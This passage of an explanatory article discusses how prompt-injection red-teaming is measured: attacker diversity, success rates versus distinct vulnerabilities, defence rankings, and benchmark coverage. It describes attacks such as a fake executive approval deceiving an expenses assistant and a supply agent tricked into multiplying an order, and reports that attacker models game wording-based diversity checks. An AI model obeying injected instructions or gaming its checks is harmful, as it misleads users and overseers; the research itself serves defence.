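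The researchers then trained the model separately on each collection and tested both versions with three unfamiliar attacks. In its worst result, the version trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other version. The researchers suspect that the larger collection was only slightly more varied.

The evidence is only suggestive. A difference of eight tasks in 40 could be due to chance. The larger collection did worse in three of the four setups, but that would happen fairly often even if neither collection were better. The researchers also picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the failure rates don't represent ordinary use.

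Both attacking programs had checks meant to encourage variety, but the checks measured differences in wording. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), which introduced RL-Hammer, reports that attacker models tend to exploit such measures. According to Zorz, RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

Other studies have found that a search with a lower attack success rate (ASR) can find a wider variety of vulnerabilities. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes a comparison of two search methods from an earlier study, ASPIRE. The search that only refined known attacks had an ASR of 45.5 per cent and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the one that only looked for new attacks had an ASR of 40.0 per cent and found 81.

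The choice of measure can also change the ranking of defences. In the same study, PIGuard lowered the ASR more than MELON or Spotlighting did, but MELON removed the largest share of distinct vulnerabilities, 18.8 per cent compared with 12.5 per cent for PIGuard. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked at least once.

Damianakis and Psounis explain why missing techniques matter. Let $R_c$ be the share of scenarios in which a model withstands the best attacks of class $c$. If a benchmark tests only some classes, $S$, out of all classes, $C$, then

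$$\min_{c\in S} R_c \ge \min_{c\in C} R_c$$

The worst result in the benchmark can therefore be better than the true worst result, but never worse. In one cited test, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60 per cent of scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. When the attacker used only one technique, imitating the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in 36 per cent. The general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.

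The same techniques also recur across applications. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* analyses 1,433 winning attacks from a contest the company ran with researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. A fake executive approval deceived an expenses assistant, and much the same approach made a supply agent multiply an order by 50. Lambda concludes that testing one type of application at a time isn't enough. Attacking ten applications with one technique provides less evidence than ten independent tests, but the technique may work far more often in one application than in another, so developers need results for each application.

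*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking the mix of attacks alongside their success rate. Reporting a separate success rate for each technique in each cell would be even more informative, but it would require many more scored replies. Combining b3's ten applications and three levels with the six broad classes of technique in *AutoPI* would give 180 cells per model. At 100 attempts per cell, each model would need 18,000 scored replies, nearly six times as many as b3 uses now.
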